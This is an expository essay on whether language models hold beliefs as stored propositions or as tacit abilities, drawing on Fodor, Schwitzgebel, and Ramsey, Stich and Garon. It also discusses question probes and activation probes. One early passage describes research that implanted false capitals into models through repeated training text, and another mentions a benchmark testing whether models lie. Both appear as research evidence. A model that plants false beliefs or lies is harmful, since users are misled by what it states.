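# Language model beliefs: stored propositions, or answers assembled from tacit understanding

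## What it means to ask where a model's belief is before it answers

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text it is given. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Users often talk about what a model "believes", and philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what that word could refer to inside the program. The model may already have a stored statement that it repeats when asked, or it may have only abilities, with the opinion forming as it answers.

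Suppose someone tests a model on one fact in five separate conversations. In the first, they ask, "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" In the second, they ask the same question in French. The third is a multiple-choice question listing Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra and Perth. In the fourth, a traveller who wants to spend a day in the Australian capital asks for a flight and an itinerary without naming the city. In the fifth, the model is offered a bet that wins two dollars if Canberra is the capital and loses one if it is not. A good model will answer "yes", "oui" and C, suggest a flight to Canberra, and accept the bet. These outputs share almost no text. What, if anything, do they have in common inside the model?

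Accepting a bet can reveal less about someone's confidence than it seems to. Suppose a bet gains r dollars if a statement is true and loses one dollar if it is false. For someone who gives the statement probability p, the bet is worth taking when pr is greater than 1 − p, that is, when p is greater than 1/(r + 1). Accepting at two dollars to one therefore shows only a confidence above one third. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, used equivalences of this sort to test how consistent a model's outputs are with each other. They gave each model 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three fields: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the villain in the party game Werewolf, and pairs of conditions in social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical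 model in which a single number per case, read as a degree of belief, had to account for all 16 outputs. This worked for the strongest models. The number inferred from one group of outputs could be used to rank the rest correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models were noisier, and often needed more confidence to act when the same choice was presented as a bet. The study covers only outputs and leaves open what internal state, if any, the number corresponds to.

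A model's outputs can also conflict sharply with one another. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained eight models on text containing false capitals, such as Berlin for France, with each falsehood repeated 1,000 times. In a direct test, the models then preferred the false capital to the true one in 95.8 to 100 per cent of cases. The models also played a game in which they answered seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the country's capital was among four named cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick one city from a board of eight. In the game, they chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on the same text with the true capitals. Part of the difference between the two tests arises because the rule corrects any single wrong answer. But when the smallest model was asked one question that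 separated the true city from the false one, it favoured the false city's side on only 42.4 per cent of boards, though it had failed the direct test every time. A model may well represent a falsehood learned by repetition differently from a fact found in thousands of ordinary texts, so its outputs could be more consistent about Canberra than about Berlin. But someone who had seen only the direct answers would have credited these models with a belief that mostly did not show in the game.

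### Propositions, standing beliefs and occurrent judgements

The English and French questions are about the same proposition, which is the philosophers' term for what a declarative sentence says. A proposition can be true or false, and different sentences, even in different languages, can express it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss", which express the same proposition. A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing, hoping, doubting or wanting. If a minister believes that Canberra is the capital and a resident of Sydney regrets it, they have different attitudes towards the same proposition.

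To find a belief inside a model, researchers have to identify both a proposition and the model's attitude toward it. If they find only that the model is representing the concepts *Canberra* and *capital*, they cannot tell whether it is representing that Canberra is the capital or that it is not. Even if they find the whole proposition, they still do not know the attitude, since the model might represent the proposition as true or merely suppose it for the sake of a story.

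Most of what people believe they are not thinking about. An Australian who is asleep still believes that Canberra is the capital. This is a standing belief, one that a person holds even while it is not in mind. When a quiz question wakes the matter up and she takes it to be true there and then, she makes an occurrent judgement. (Many philosophers say "dispositional" where "standing" appears here. The word invites confusion with dispositionalism, a theory of what belief is.)

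Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, observe that the distinction between standing and occurrent beliefs presupposes that beliefs can be stored. On this picture, a stored belief is standing, and it becomes occurrent when something activates it. If believing is instead having a pattern of dispositions, a passing judgement is at most a sign of that pattern, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that on a strict version of this view there may be no occurrent beliefs at all. This is one reason to speak of occurrent *judgements* rather than occurrent *beliefs*.

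### Weights, activations and context

Asking where a standing belief could be in a model requires a rough idea of how the program works. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) and *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describe the steps. The program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention lets the list at one position take in information from earlier positions, and a second operation reworks each list separately. After the last layer, the program computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one and adds it to the text. It then repeats these steps on the longer text to produce the next token of the answer.

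There are three places in this process where something could be held.

The weights are the numbers that govern what the layers do. Training sets them, first on a huge corpus of text and code and then on examples of good conversation, and they stay the same in every conversation afterwards. The activations are the numbers the layers compute while processing a particular text. The program keeps some of them for use at later tokens. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that in Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized model, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions. The context is the text of one conversation so far, including the model's own earlier words.

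The example needed five separate conversations because in a single one the model could answer the French question by looking back at its English "yes", and the agreement would show only that it can copy. Only the weights carry over between separate conversations, except in chatbots that paste notes from old conversations into new ones. So if the five answers have a common source, it is either in the weights or in a pattern of activations that the weights produce anew each time.

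In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) suggests that a neural network's weights would encode standing attitudes and its activations would encode occurrent ones. On this proposal, the model's belief about Canberra is in the weights between conversations, as the sleeper's belief is in her brain, and the question brings it into the activations.

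Chalmers offers the mapping in passing, with a "roughly speaking", and it is best treated as a hypothesis to test. It has two gaps even before any experiment. Everything a model can do depends on its weights, including its use of French verbs, so "in the weights" does not yet distinguish a stored statement about Canberra from a general skill that produces the right city when needed. The mapping also leaves out the context. If a user mentions that her sister has moved to Canberra, the model might suggest a visit there twenty messages later. The information outlasts its first use, much as a standing belief does, yet no weight changes. Smolin and Wilder let two models reason several times about the same case, then asked for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers was associated with which piece of reasoning was in the context, so the context made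 a large difference to what the model would report even with the weights and the case held constant.

### Whether, in what form, and when

Discussions of "model beliefs" tend to conflate three questions: whether a model has beliefs, what form they take, and when they arise.

Most of the attention has gone to whether models have beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers this question for language agents, which are programs that use a language model to pursue goals. It works through theories of belief that place increasingly strong demands on a system's internal structure, and concludes that almost all of them suggest that such agents can have beliefs. Other writers regard the idea as a category error or a useful pretence. Millière and Buckner survey the range of views.

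Whether a model has beliefs is largely a separate question from the form in which it stores information. Someone may hold that a model believes Canberra is the capital of Australia but deny that it contains any statement to that effect. Someone else may deny that a model believes anything but grant that its weights contain a record of the fact, as a printed atlas does. The form of a representation is also separate from when it comes to exist. A model asked for 17 times 23 may write "391" into its context and use the figure from then on. That representation is explicit, but it did not exist before the question. A model may also have been ready to say "Canberra" since training without storing the fact as a sentence.

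This section is about what form a model's beliefs take and when they come to exist. A term from a later paper lets us discuss this without first settling whether models have minds. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes the models people talk to as having "quasi-beliefs". A system has a quasi-belief that Canberra is the capital if its behaviour can suitably be interpreted as that of something that believes it. Interpretationists, who hold that a system has whatever beliefs best make sense of its behaviour, would simply call this belief. Chalmers stipulates the term without claiming that quasi-beliefs are or aren't real beliefs, so a reader who doubts that models believe anything can read "belief" as "quasi-belief" from here on.

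The definition of a quasi-belief is deliberately undemanding. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat has quasi-beliefs about where the walls are, as Chalmers himself points out in a passage that the blogger Ben Congdon quotes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025). Congdon complains that such a broad definition dilutes the notion, and adds that a single instruction to play a villain can flip a model's quasi-beliefs. This makes it hard to say that *the model* has one settled view. It matters less for the use of the term here, since we can still investigate the form and origin of a quasi-belief that changes with context. It seems more important that the definition mentions only behaviour, so two systems can share a quasi-belief and have nothing alike inside. Attributing one to a model therefore leaves open what form it takes.

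### Two things called a probe

Researchers use the word "probe" for two different methods of looking for these states. Tian and Rizoiu's "direct probe" is a question put to the model. Millière and Buckner use the word for a small classifier trained on the model's activations. We call the first a *question probe* and the second an *activation probe*.

All five Canberra prompts are question probes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, also uses question probes. It is a consistency audit, because it attributes a belief to a model when the model's answers to several related questions agree. A question probe is easy to run and works on any model, but it shows only the model's output, which many different internal processes could have produced.

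To make an activation probe, a researcher runs many true and false sentences through the model, records the activations at one layer, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier then does well on new sentences, the activations carry information about truth. This is only a correlation, since the model might not use that information. To test whether it does, researchers alter the activations and check whether the output changes to match. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) report in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* that they could reliably change what the models did by pushing activations along the directions their probes had found.

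Question probes and activation probes can only measure a model while it is processing text, because a question starts the process that produces the answer and activations exist only during processing. If the weights hold a belief about Canberra between conversations, both probes detect it through what the weights do once they are given a text. Any claim that the belief was there beforehand is therefore an inference, and the stored-proposition and tacit-understanding accounts draw it differently.

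### The stored record and the ability

According to representationalism, a belief is a representation of a proposition, stored in memory and ready for use. Philosophers often describe it as a sentence in a "belief box". On this view, a model that believes Canberra is the capital of Australia has an item with that content, presumably in its weights, put there by training. The answers to the five prompts agree because they all draw on this item. Some beliefs can be tacit, with no item of their own, if they follow quickly from what is stored. When the model answers the direct question correctly and then sends the traveller to Sydney, it had the belief all along but failed to use it in planning.

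On the other picture, there is no such item, or it has no special importance. To believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia is to be disposed to say so, plan by it, bet on it and be surprised by evidence against it. Mandelbaum and Ballarini compare belief in this sense to a personality trait: there need be no single inner state that makes a person extraverted. The conduct may come from tacit understanding, an ability that does not itself consist of propositions. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) gives the example of a chess grandmaster's sense of position, which shows in the play even when the player cannot put it into words. Not everyone would call such a state a belief; *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) notes that tacit knowledge often serves only a narrow range of tasks, whereas beliefs serve many. On this picture, training left the model with many abilities concerning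 Australia, cities and questions, and the proposition about Canberra is our summary of what they produce. The proposition may not appear in words until the model answers. If a model says "Canberra" but books a flight to Sydney when asked for one to the capital, it has the ability in one kind of task and lacks it in another, rather than having lost a stored record. There may be no further fact about which city it really took to be the capital.

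## Belief as a stored proposition

A representationalist would say there is a further fact about which city the model took to be the capital, and that this fact depends on what the model has stored. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor gave this view its best-known form. He argued that people think in an inner "language of thought", which is different from any spoken language. Its sentences are states of the brain. Like spoken sentences, they have meaningful parts, and the meaning of the whole depends on how the parts fit together.

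This view takes the ordinary computer as its model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a spreadsheet in which column B is always twice column A. When someone types 4 into cell A1, the computer forms a string of machine code that means "numerical value 4 in cell A1". A rule then produces another string, meaning "numerical value 8 in cell B1", and an 8 appears on the screen. The rule responds only to the form of the first string, but the result makes sense because form and meaning correspond. A robot could store the machine-code sentence for "the chemical formula for water is H2O" in the same way and retrieve it when someone asks what water is made of.

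According to Fodor, people believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia if they have an inner sentence with that content and it plays the right role in their thinking. The role makes it a belief rather than a hope or a supposition. A sentence in the "belief box" is available as a premise in reasoning and planning. Suppose a traveller wants to spend a day in the Australian capital. The goal *I am in the capital of Australia* brings up the stored sentence *the capital of Australia is Canberra*. A rule then replaces "the capital of Australia" in the goal with "Canberra", and the new goal, *I am in Canberra*, leads to a search for flights.

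Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, who defend a view close to Fodor's, complain that people take the box too literally. To them, it is a way of separating believing from wanting, and it leaves open how memory is organised. They think people keep beliefs in many separate stores, which can contradict each other. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that a nearby railway ran east–west, and that the two were parallel. On this account, he could believe all three as long as he did not retrieve them together. A model that answers "Canberra" and then books a flight to Sydney might likewise have two conflicting records and use a different one for each task.

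### Four commitments

In *industrial grade realism about beliefs* (2019), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who rejects this view, tried to define it through four theses that seemed to him implicit in the work of Fodor, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum. He restated them more carefully in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025). He was writing about people, but each thesis has a counterpart for language models.

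*Presence* is the thesis that someone who believes something normally has a representation with that content somewhere in their mind. A model that met this condition would contain a representation with the content that Canberra is the capital of Australia before anyone asked. Having the concepts *Canberra* and *capital* and a skill for combining them would not be enough. Language agents can meet the condition more easily because they keep notes in English, and *AI Wellbeing* argues that they have beliefs in Fodor's sense. But these notes are text that the underlying model reads, and the model doesn't need a note to tell it the capital of Australia, so we still have to ask what is in its weights.

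*Discreteness* is the thesis that a representation is either present or absent, apart from rare and brief borderline cases. For a model, this would mean that it acquired its record that Canberra is Australia's capital at some fairly definite point in training. Training changes the weights in very small steps, but this does not rule out Discreteness, because small steps can add up to a sudden change. A model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 is not a clear counterexample either, since it might have a complete record that it does not always retrieve, or a complete record that Canberra is *probably* the capital. Chalmers has proposed "thought logging", keeping a running list of an AI system's propositional attitudes. Such a list would be easiest to write for a model that satisfied both Presence and Discreteness, since each attitude would be either present or absent.

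*Kinematics* is the thesis that rational actions are caused by beliefs and desires that interact because of what they are about, or because of structural features that correspond to what they are about. Inferences are caused by beliefs that interact in the same way. If a model satisfied this thesis, its record about Canberra would combine with some representation of the traveller's aim to produce the suggested flight. A model that suggested Canberra only because the word often appears near "Australia" and "itinerary" would give the right answer without satisfying the thesis.

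*Specificity* adds that particular beliefs play this role and closely related ones do not. There would have to be a fact about whether the model used *Canberra is the capital of Australia* or *the Australian parliament sits in Canberra* when it chose the flight. Ideally, a researcher could test this by deleting one belief, leaving the other, and checking whether the booking changes. The closest existing experiments try to edit single facts in a model's weights.

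In the comments on the 2019 post, Mandelbaum called the description fair, with quibbles about Kinematics and Specificity. For instance, he is not sure that desires exist, since beliefs might drive action by themselves. Schwitzgebel had also objected that the four theses suit the computer science of the 1970s and 1980s better than recent approaches such as deep learning, the method behind language models. Mandelbaum partly agreed, saying that deep learning seemed deeply at odds with a language of thought, but this did not worry him because he did not think it was a model of the human mind. He also passed on Quilty-Dunn's point that there may be no conflict, because it is hard to know what a deep-learning system ends up representing. Someone who accepts Fodor's account of people can therefore still doubt that language models have beliefs of this form.

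### Productivity and systematicity

One of Fodor's best-known arguments, the argument from productivity, starts from the fact that there is no obvious limit to what people can think. A person can believe that elephants despise bowling, or that 245 + 382 = 627, without having come across either idea before. A finite brain cannot have a separate ready-made state for every such thought, but it could combine a finite stock of parts in an unlimited number of ways, as we do with words. So the representations behind thought probably have reusable parts.

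The argument from systematicity is about which abilities come together. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, give the example that anyone who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann", and vice versa. This makes sense if the thought has the form I(a, b, c), where I stands for introducing and a, b and c for the three people, because whoever can build I(a, b, c) from its parts already has everything needed to build I(b, c, a). The same structure explains some inferences. A thinker can replace "Ann" in the first sentence with "someone" to infer "Someone introduced Bill to Claire", and this works for any name.

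A system of symbols could be designed so that "Ann" may only come first, but this would take an extra rule, which would need a justification. By contrast, nothing in the general design of neural networks guarantees that a network able to process the first sentence can process the second, so anyone who proposes such a network as a theory of thought has to explain why the two abilities always go together. Fodor made this argument with the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn in 1988.

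This is a claim about what explains an ability, not about what networks can do. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with only four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A speaker could manage with a list of the four. But if every speaker had all four, the list would not explain why none of them had only three. So when a chatbot correctly handles sentences about Ann and Bill in either order, this does not show that its representations have parts. If they don't, then something else can produce the same behaviour.

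Goodale and Mascarenhas also doubt that networks have caught up even in behaviour. They retested a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had presented in 2023 as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Lake and Baroni trained it on many tiny artificial languages, each with four words for coloured discs and three for operations on them. If "fep" meant a red disc and "blicket" meant "three times", then "fep blicket" meant three red discs. The network had to apply an operation to a colour word it had seen only on its own. Goodale and Mascarenhas found that it did poorly on rules only slightly different from those in its training, and that it was unsystematic even on many problems of the familiar kind. This is evidence against one small network and one way of training it, but only weak evidence about large language models, which have learned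 from far more text.

Even if both arguments succeed, they support only Fodor's claim that thoughts have parts, not his claim that beliefs are stored before anyone needs them. Productivity may even count against storage, since nobody has stored the answers to all the sums they could do. A person who comes to believe that 245 + 382 = 627 most likely puts that thought together while adding. A model could also build structured representations of propositions only when someone asks a question.

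### Evidence from psychology

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum rely more on experiments. Their first premise is that psychologists have found regularities in how people acquire, store and change beliefs, many of which we would not predict from common sense. They then claim that the best explanation of these regularities is that people have inner states with contents and structure, which act on each other. Their last premise is that beliefs are whatever states best explain such regularities. They conclude that beliefs are structured representations.

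One of their examples is an experiment that the psychologists Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith published in 1959. Participants did a pointless task, repeatedly turning knobs a quarter-turn. The experimenters then asked them to tell the people waiting to take part that the study was fun. They paid some participants $20 for this lie and others $1, and afterwards asked everyone how much they had liked the task. Those paid $1 said they had liked it more than those paid $20 did.

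The usual explanation is that the people paid $1 held three conflicting beliefs: that they had lied, that they had no good reason to, and that they were decent people. Psychologists call the resulting discomfort *cognitive dissonance*. The participants could relieve it by deciding that the task had been fun after all, which would mean they had not lied. The people paid $20 already had a reason to lie, so they had less discomfort to relieve. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that this explanation works only if beliefs are real states that can conflict because of their contents. A list of what each participant was disposed to say and do before and after would record the change but not explain it.

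Their other main evidence is about inference. In 2012, Carlo Reverberi and colleagues showed people sentences such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". When they then flashed a 3 too briefly for people to notice it consciously, people responded faster to an 8. Flashing an 8 did not make them respond faster to a 3. If people had simply associated the two numbers, one would expect the effect in both directions. The difference suggests that something in the participants' minds kept track of which number came after "if" and applied the rule automatically.

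These findings make a good case that some human thinking uses structured representations. They show less about what was stored. The participants paid $1 may have stored a sentence like *the task was boring* before anyone asked, or they may have remembered turning the knobs and formed an opinion of the task only when they had to rate it. The people in the Reverberi experiment had read the relevant sentence moments earlier. Dispositionalists, who take belief to be a pattern of action, feeling and reasoning, can also accept the findings. In his replies to comments on the 2019 post, Schwitzgebel says that his view is compatible with a language of thought underlying the pattern, although he finds this empirically implausible for most beliefs. He mainly objects to making a language of thought part of what belief is.

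### Maps

A belief might be a stored representation without being like a sentence. Some philosophers think the mind's representations are more like maps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that maps, like sentences, are productive and systematic. A few symbols can show any number of landscapes, and symbols that can show a river north of a mountain can also show the mountain north of the river. So the arguments from productivity and systematicity, which Fodor took to favour an inner language, apply to maps too.

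The sentence view and the map view differ in what happens when a belief changes. Suppose someone has believed that a mountain is 15 kilometres north of a river and learns that the distance is 20. If their beliefs are like sentences, they can correct this one without changing the others. Their beliefs about how far the mountain is from the coast, or which way to walk from there to the oasis, will stay wrong until they work out the consequences. If their beliefs are like a map, moving the mountain changes all of these at once. The map view therefore explains why people seem to update many beliefs together without effort.

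The view that a person's beliefs form a map has trouble explaining inconsistent beliefs, which people often have. A single map cannot show the same mountain in two places, so an inconsistent person would need several maps and a way to choose between them. Maps also have trouble representing beliefs that leave details open. Someone can believe that there are some lakes east of the mountain and have no opinion about their number or shape. A sentence can express just that belief, but a map has to show a particular number of lakes, each with a shape and location.

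The map view makes it harder to say whether a language model stores a given proposition. If a model's weights contained something like a map of Australia, they would contain the information that Canberra is closer to Sydney than to Perth, along with a huge number of other comparisons between cities, but no separate item for each comparison. One could say that the model has stored all of these propositions or none of them. Either way, a researcher who looked only for sentence-like records would miss the map.

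### What sent Cynthia to the fridge

In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), Schwitzgebel calls his main objection to Specificity the Problem of Causal Specification. In his example, Cynthia gets up from the couch to fetch a beer, presumably because she believes there is beer in the fridge. But she also believes that there is beer in the fridge door, that there is Lucky Lager in the fridge, that there are at least three bottles of it, and that there is cheap beer in the usual place in the kitchen. If such beliefs can differ in nine respects, such as the brand, number and place, with ten possibilities for each, there are a billion of them, and she would immediately agree to any one.

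According to Specificity, a definite set of these beliefs got Cynthia off the couch, whether it contained one, 37 or 814,406. Schwitzgebel finds this absurd. If a friend says that she went to the kitchen because she believed there was beer in the fridge, nobody would consult a brain scanner and reply that she actually went because she believed there was Lucky Lager in the door. He compares the search for the exact set to looking for the one sentence that states the cause of the First World War. There are many good descriptions, some more detailed than others, and no reason to expect that exactly one of them is right.

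A representationalist could answer that Cynthia has a single rich representation, perhaps a labelled map of the kitchen, and that all the sentences partly describe it. Schwitzgebel replies that something so complex would not fit into working memory, the small amount of information that people can actively use at one time. Cynthia could use only part of it, and we would then have to ask which part.

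I think the representationalist would do better to deny that Cynthia has a billion stored representations. She might have three or four, with the rest of her beer beliefs following quickly from these. (Whether such unstored beliefs are themselves a problem is a separate dispute.) To satisfy specificity, the representationalist then has to pick among only a handful of candidates, and it does not matter that friends can't tell which. Mandelbaum says he expects the beliefs of everyday talk to match the states psychologists discover only roughly, which would explain both why everyday talk works and where it fails. When the friend says "beer in the fridge", this can be a good approximation to whatever Cynthia retrieved.

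This answer turns the objection into an empirical question, which is difficult to settle for people. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest measuring response times, since inferring something should take longer than retrieving it. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could separate that difference from the time it takes to understand the words. Response times are even less useful with language models, because a model puts every token through the same number of layers whether the question is easy or hard. But researchers can give a model the same prompt a thousand times, change something inside it each time, and see which changes affect the answer, which they could never do with Cynthia. They could use this method to find which record the model used, if there is a fact about that. Otherwise, they would expect many different changes to have small, overlapping effects.

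### Ramsey, Stich and Garon's network

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) discussed the idea that there may be no such fact in a well-known argument about neural networks. *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* starts from how people ordinarily talk about beliefs. We assume that a person can gain or lose them one at a time. For example, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. We also assume that one belief can be at work while another is idle. Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the night at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is no longer running. Either belief would let him conclude that the butler is lying, and we assume there is a fact about whether he used the first, the second or both. Ramsey and colleagues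 use the term *propositional modularity* for the view that beliefs are separate states that have contents and cause other beliefs and actions.

They then built a network that appears to have no such states. Network A had 16 input units, four "hidden" units and one output unit. They trained it to distinguish ten true propositions, such as "Dogs have fur", from six false ones, such as "Fish have legs". They coded each proposition as 16 digits, eight for the animal and eight for the feature. "Dogs" was 11000011 and "have fur" was 00001111. Each hidden unit multiplies every input by the weight of its connection, adds the results and a number called a bias, and converts the total into an activation. The output unit does the same with the four hidden activations. Ramsey and colleagues adjusted the weights and biases by backpropagation, a standard training method, until the output was above 0.9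 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

A network of this size has 64 connections from the inputs to the hidden units, four from the hidden units to the output, and five biases. These 73 numbers hold everything it has learned. "Dogs have fur" has eight 1s in its code, so it uses 32 of the 64 input connections. "Cats have fur" uses 24 of those 32. The network also correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", and it could hardly have stored a separate record of either, since neither was in its training.

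Ramsey and colleagues compare this with an older kind of memory model, the semantic network, in which each proposition has its own node and one can delete a node without touching the rest. They trained a second network, Network B, on the same 16 propositions plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and no part of it was the added proposition. They also point out that one could train any number of networks that get "Dogs have fur" right, and that these would have nothing in common that one could describe in terms of units and weights. Common sense treats people who believe that dogs have fur as alike in some psychological respect. (The comparison between A and B is weaker evidence than it looks. Networks that start training from different random weights usually end up different throughout even if they learn exactly the same propositions.)

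Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, lays out the argument in steps:

1. The network has no separate parts that represent individual propositions.
2. So the representation of a particular proposition cannot play a causal role in what the network does.
3. Common sense assumes that particular beliefs do play causal roles on particular occasions.
4. So if networks like this are the best models of human thinking, common-sense psychology is false.

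Ramsey and colleagues went further and concluded that if human memory works like Network A, there are no beliefs at all, just as there turned out to be no phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. They did not claim that human memory does work this way, and they expected Fodor and Pylyshyn to welcome the argument as a reason to reject such networks.

One reply is that the separate items might be there but hard to see. A word processor can scatter a sentence across a computer's memory, and a user can still delete that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that this was possible and that discovering it would seriously undermine their argument, but they saw no reason to expect it. They were probably right about Network A, which had four hidden units for 16 propositions and so could not have given each proposition its own unit. A language model has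 billions of weights and much more room for separate records, but training may not use the room that way.

Others looked for the stored propositions in the activations. When Network A processes "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and each proposition has its own set of values. Ramsey and colleagues answered that standing beliefs last, whereas the network has each pattern only while it is processing that proposition, and can have only one pattern at a time. The limit of one pattern does not apply to language models, which compute activations for every token of a text and keep many of them, but these activations are also lost when the conversation ends.

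The network does keep its disposition to produce the right pattern when someone enters the proposition. Ramsey and colleagues accepted this but denied that such dispositions are separate in the way beliefs are supposed to be, because they all depend on the same weights. They argued that if Clouseau's brain were like Network A, it would make no sense to say that his disposition about the train helped produce his conclusion while his disposition about the hotel did nothing.

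Egan thinks they expected one kind of state to serve as both standing and occurrent beliefs. Standing beliefs could instead depend on the weights and occurrent ones on the activations, much as Chalmers later suggested for AI systems. She also rejects the move from step 1 to step 2, because something can have effects even if it is spread out and mixed up with other things. Geneticists say that a certain gene causes sickle cell anaemia. In biochemical terms, the gene is a complicated arrangement of molecules that may not be a natural unit, but that doesn't make the geneticists wrong. Similarly, a belief about Canberra could be a real cause of what a model does even if it doesn't appear in a description of the individual weights.

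In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Forster and Saidel (1994) tried to settle the matter by building a small network with distributed representations. Egan reports that one could add or delete a single representation in this network. Ramsey objected that the parts of the network that acted separately were not truly distributed. His objection makes it hard to say what would count as a counterexample. If having separable beliefs means a network is not distributed, no such network can refute the original argument, but the argument may then apply to few interesting networks.

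Andy Clark proposed that a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it, a test that does not require looking inside the person's head. For example, I would not have called an ambulance if I had not believed there had been a car crash, but I would have called one whatever I believed about cats and fur. Stich replies in *Do True Believers Exist?* by returning to the Clouseau example. Suppose Clouseau used his belief about the train to infer that the butler was lying. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that his belief about the train was not the cause. Removing a fact from a language model to test whether the model was using it raises the same difficulty, because the model may reach the same answer another way.

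By this time Stich no longer inferred "there are no beliefs" from "common sense is wrong about beliefs". Ancient astronomers were badly wrong about the planets, but nobody concludes that the planets they described did not exist. People did conclude that phlogiston did not exist when the theory of it turned out to be wrong. Stich came to think that there is probably no correct rule for deciding which conclusion to draw in cases like belief. If language models turn out to have no separate records of what they seem to believe, some people will say that they have no beliefs, and others will say that beliefs were never what Fodor thought they were.

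## Beliefs that follow from what is stored but are not stored themselves

Anyone who believes that there are eight planets in the solar system also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to raise a problem for representationalism. If each belief needs its own record in memory, learning one fact about the planets would require infinitely many records. The same problem applies to language models. A model that believes Canberra is the capital of Australia presumably also believes that Sydney and Perth are not the capital, and that the capital is not in Peru.

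Someone who thinks there are eight planets seems to believe already that there are fewer than eleven, even if they have never considered the question. They would agree at once if asked, would be astonished to hear that there were twelve, and would happily buy a case with ten compartments for a child's model planets. A representationalist could reply that nobody believes it until the question comes up, but it is hard to say what else belief would require.

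### A few records and what follows from them

Representationalists more often answer by dividing beliefs into two kinds: core beliefs, which each have their own record, and tacit beliefs, which have no record but whose contents follow quickly from those of core beliefs. For example, a person with the record *there are eight planets* tacitly believes that there are fewer than nine. Hartry Field, William Lycan and Mark Crimmins, among others, worked on this idea between the late 1970s and the early 1990s.

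This also helps explain Cynthia's beliefs about her fridge. Suppose her stored record is that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door. It follows that there are fewer than five. Since she also knows that Lucky Lager is a cheap beer, it follows that there is beer in the door and cheap beer in the fridge.

In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, Schwitzgebel calls this a substantial retreat from Presence, the thesis that a believer normally has a representation with the content of the belief. If Cynthia had records for even one per cent of her billion beliefs about the beer, she would have ten million records about one fridge. So nearly all beliefs must be tacit, and having a representation with the belief's content is rare rather than normal. The representationalist can instead say that to believe something is to have a record from which it quickly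 follows. This is still a claim about what is inside people, but what a person believes now depends heavily on what counts as "quickly follows".

The border between core and tacit beliefs could be sharp if a record either exists or does not, but the border between tacit beliefs and things a person does not believe cannot be, because some derivations are only slightly slower than others. That vagueness is not a serious fault in itself, since many useful words, such as "tall", have vague borders. It would be more serious if speed of derivation put the border in the wrong place.

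Someone who thinks beliefs are like maps may not need tacit beliefs here, since one diagram of the solar system covers all these propositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the worry that this view gives people too many beliefs. For instance, any accurate world map shows that Canberra is further south than Cape Town, but a person could have a fairly accurate map in their head and still be surprised to hear it.

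### Is 112 divisible by 3?

A whole number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. For 112, the sum is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, so 112 is not divisible by 3. People who know the rule can work this out in seconds. If being able to derive something quickly is enough for tacitly believing it, they believed that 112 is not divisible by 3 before they did the sum. Schwitzgebel finds this implausible and thinks they were only *disposed to believe* it, except perhaps for people who spend a lot of time thinking about which numbers divide which.

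The philosopher Robert Audi discussed this distinction in 1994. In the terms used here, it separates a standing belief from a disposition to form one. Asking an Australian to name the country's capital brings a standing belief to mind. A person who knows the digit rule is ready to form a belief about 112, and forms it when asked. An observer who hears only the answers will have trouble telling the two cases apart, since both people answer correctly and promptly.

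The difference is easier to see if the observer makes a false statement instead of asking a question. The Australian will object if told that Perth is the capital. A person who is told that 112 is divisible by 3 and has not added the digits may accept it or start adding, because they had no opinion on the matter. By this test, people do believe that there are fewer than eleven planets. The test seems to classify most cases correctly. However, a representationalist who relies on it is sorting beliefs by how people would react, which is how dispositionalists define belief.

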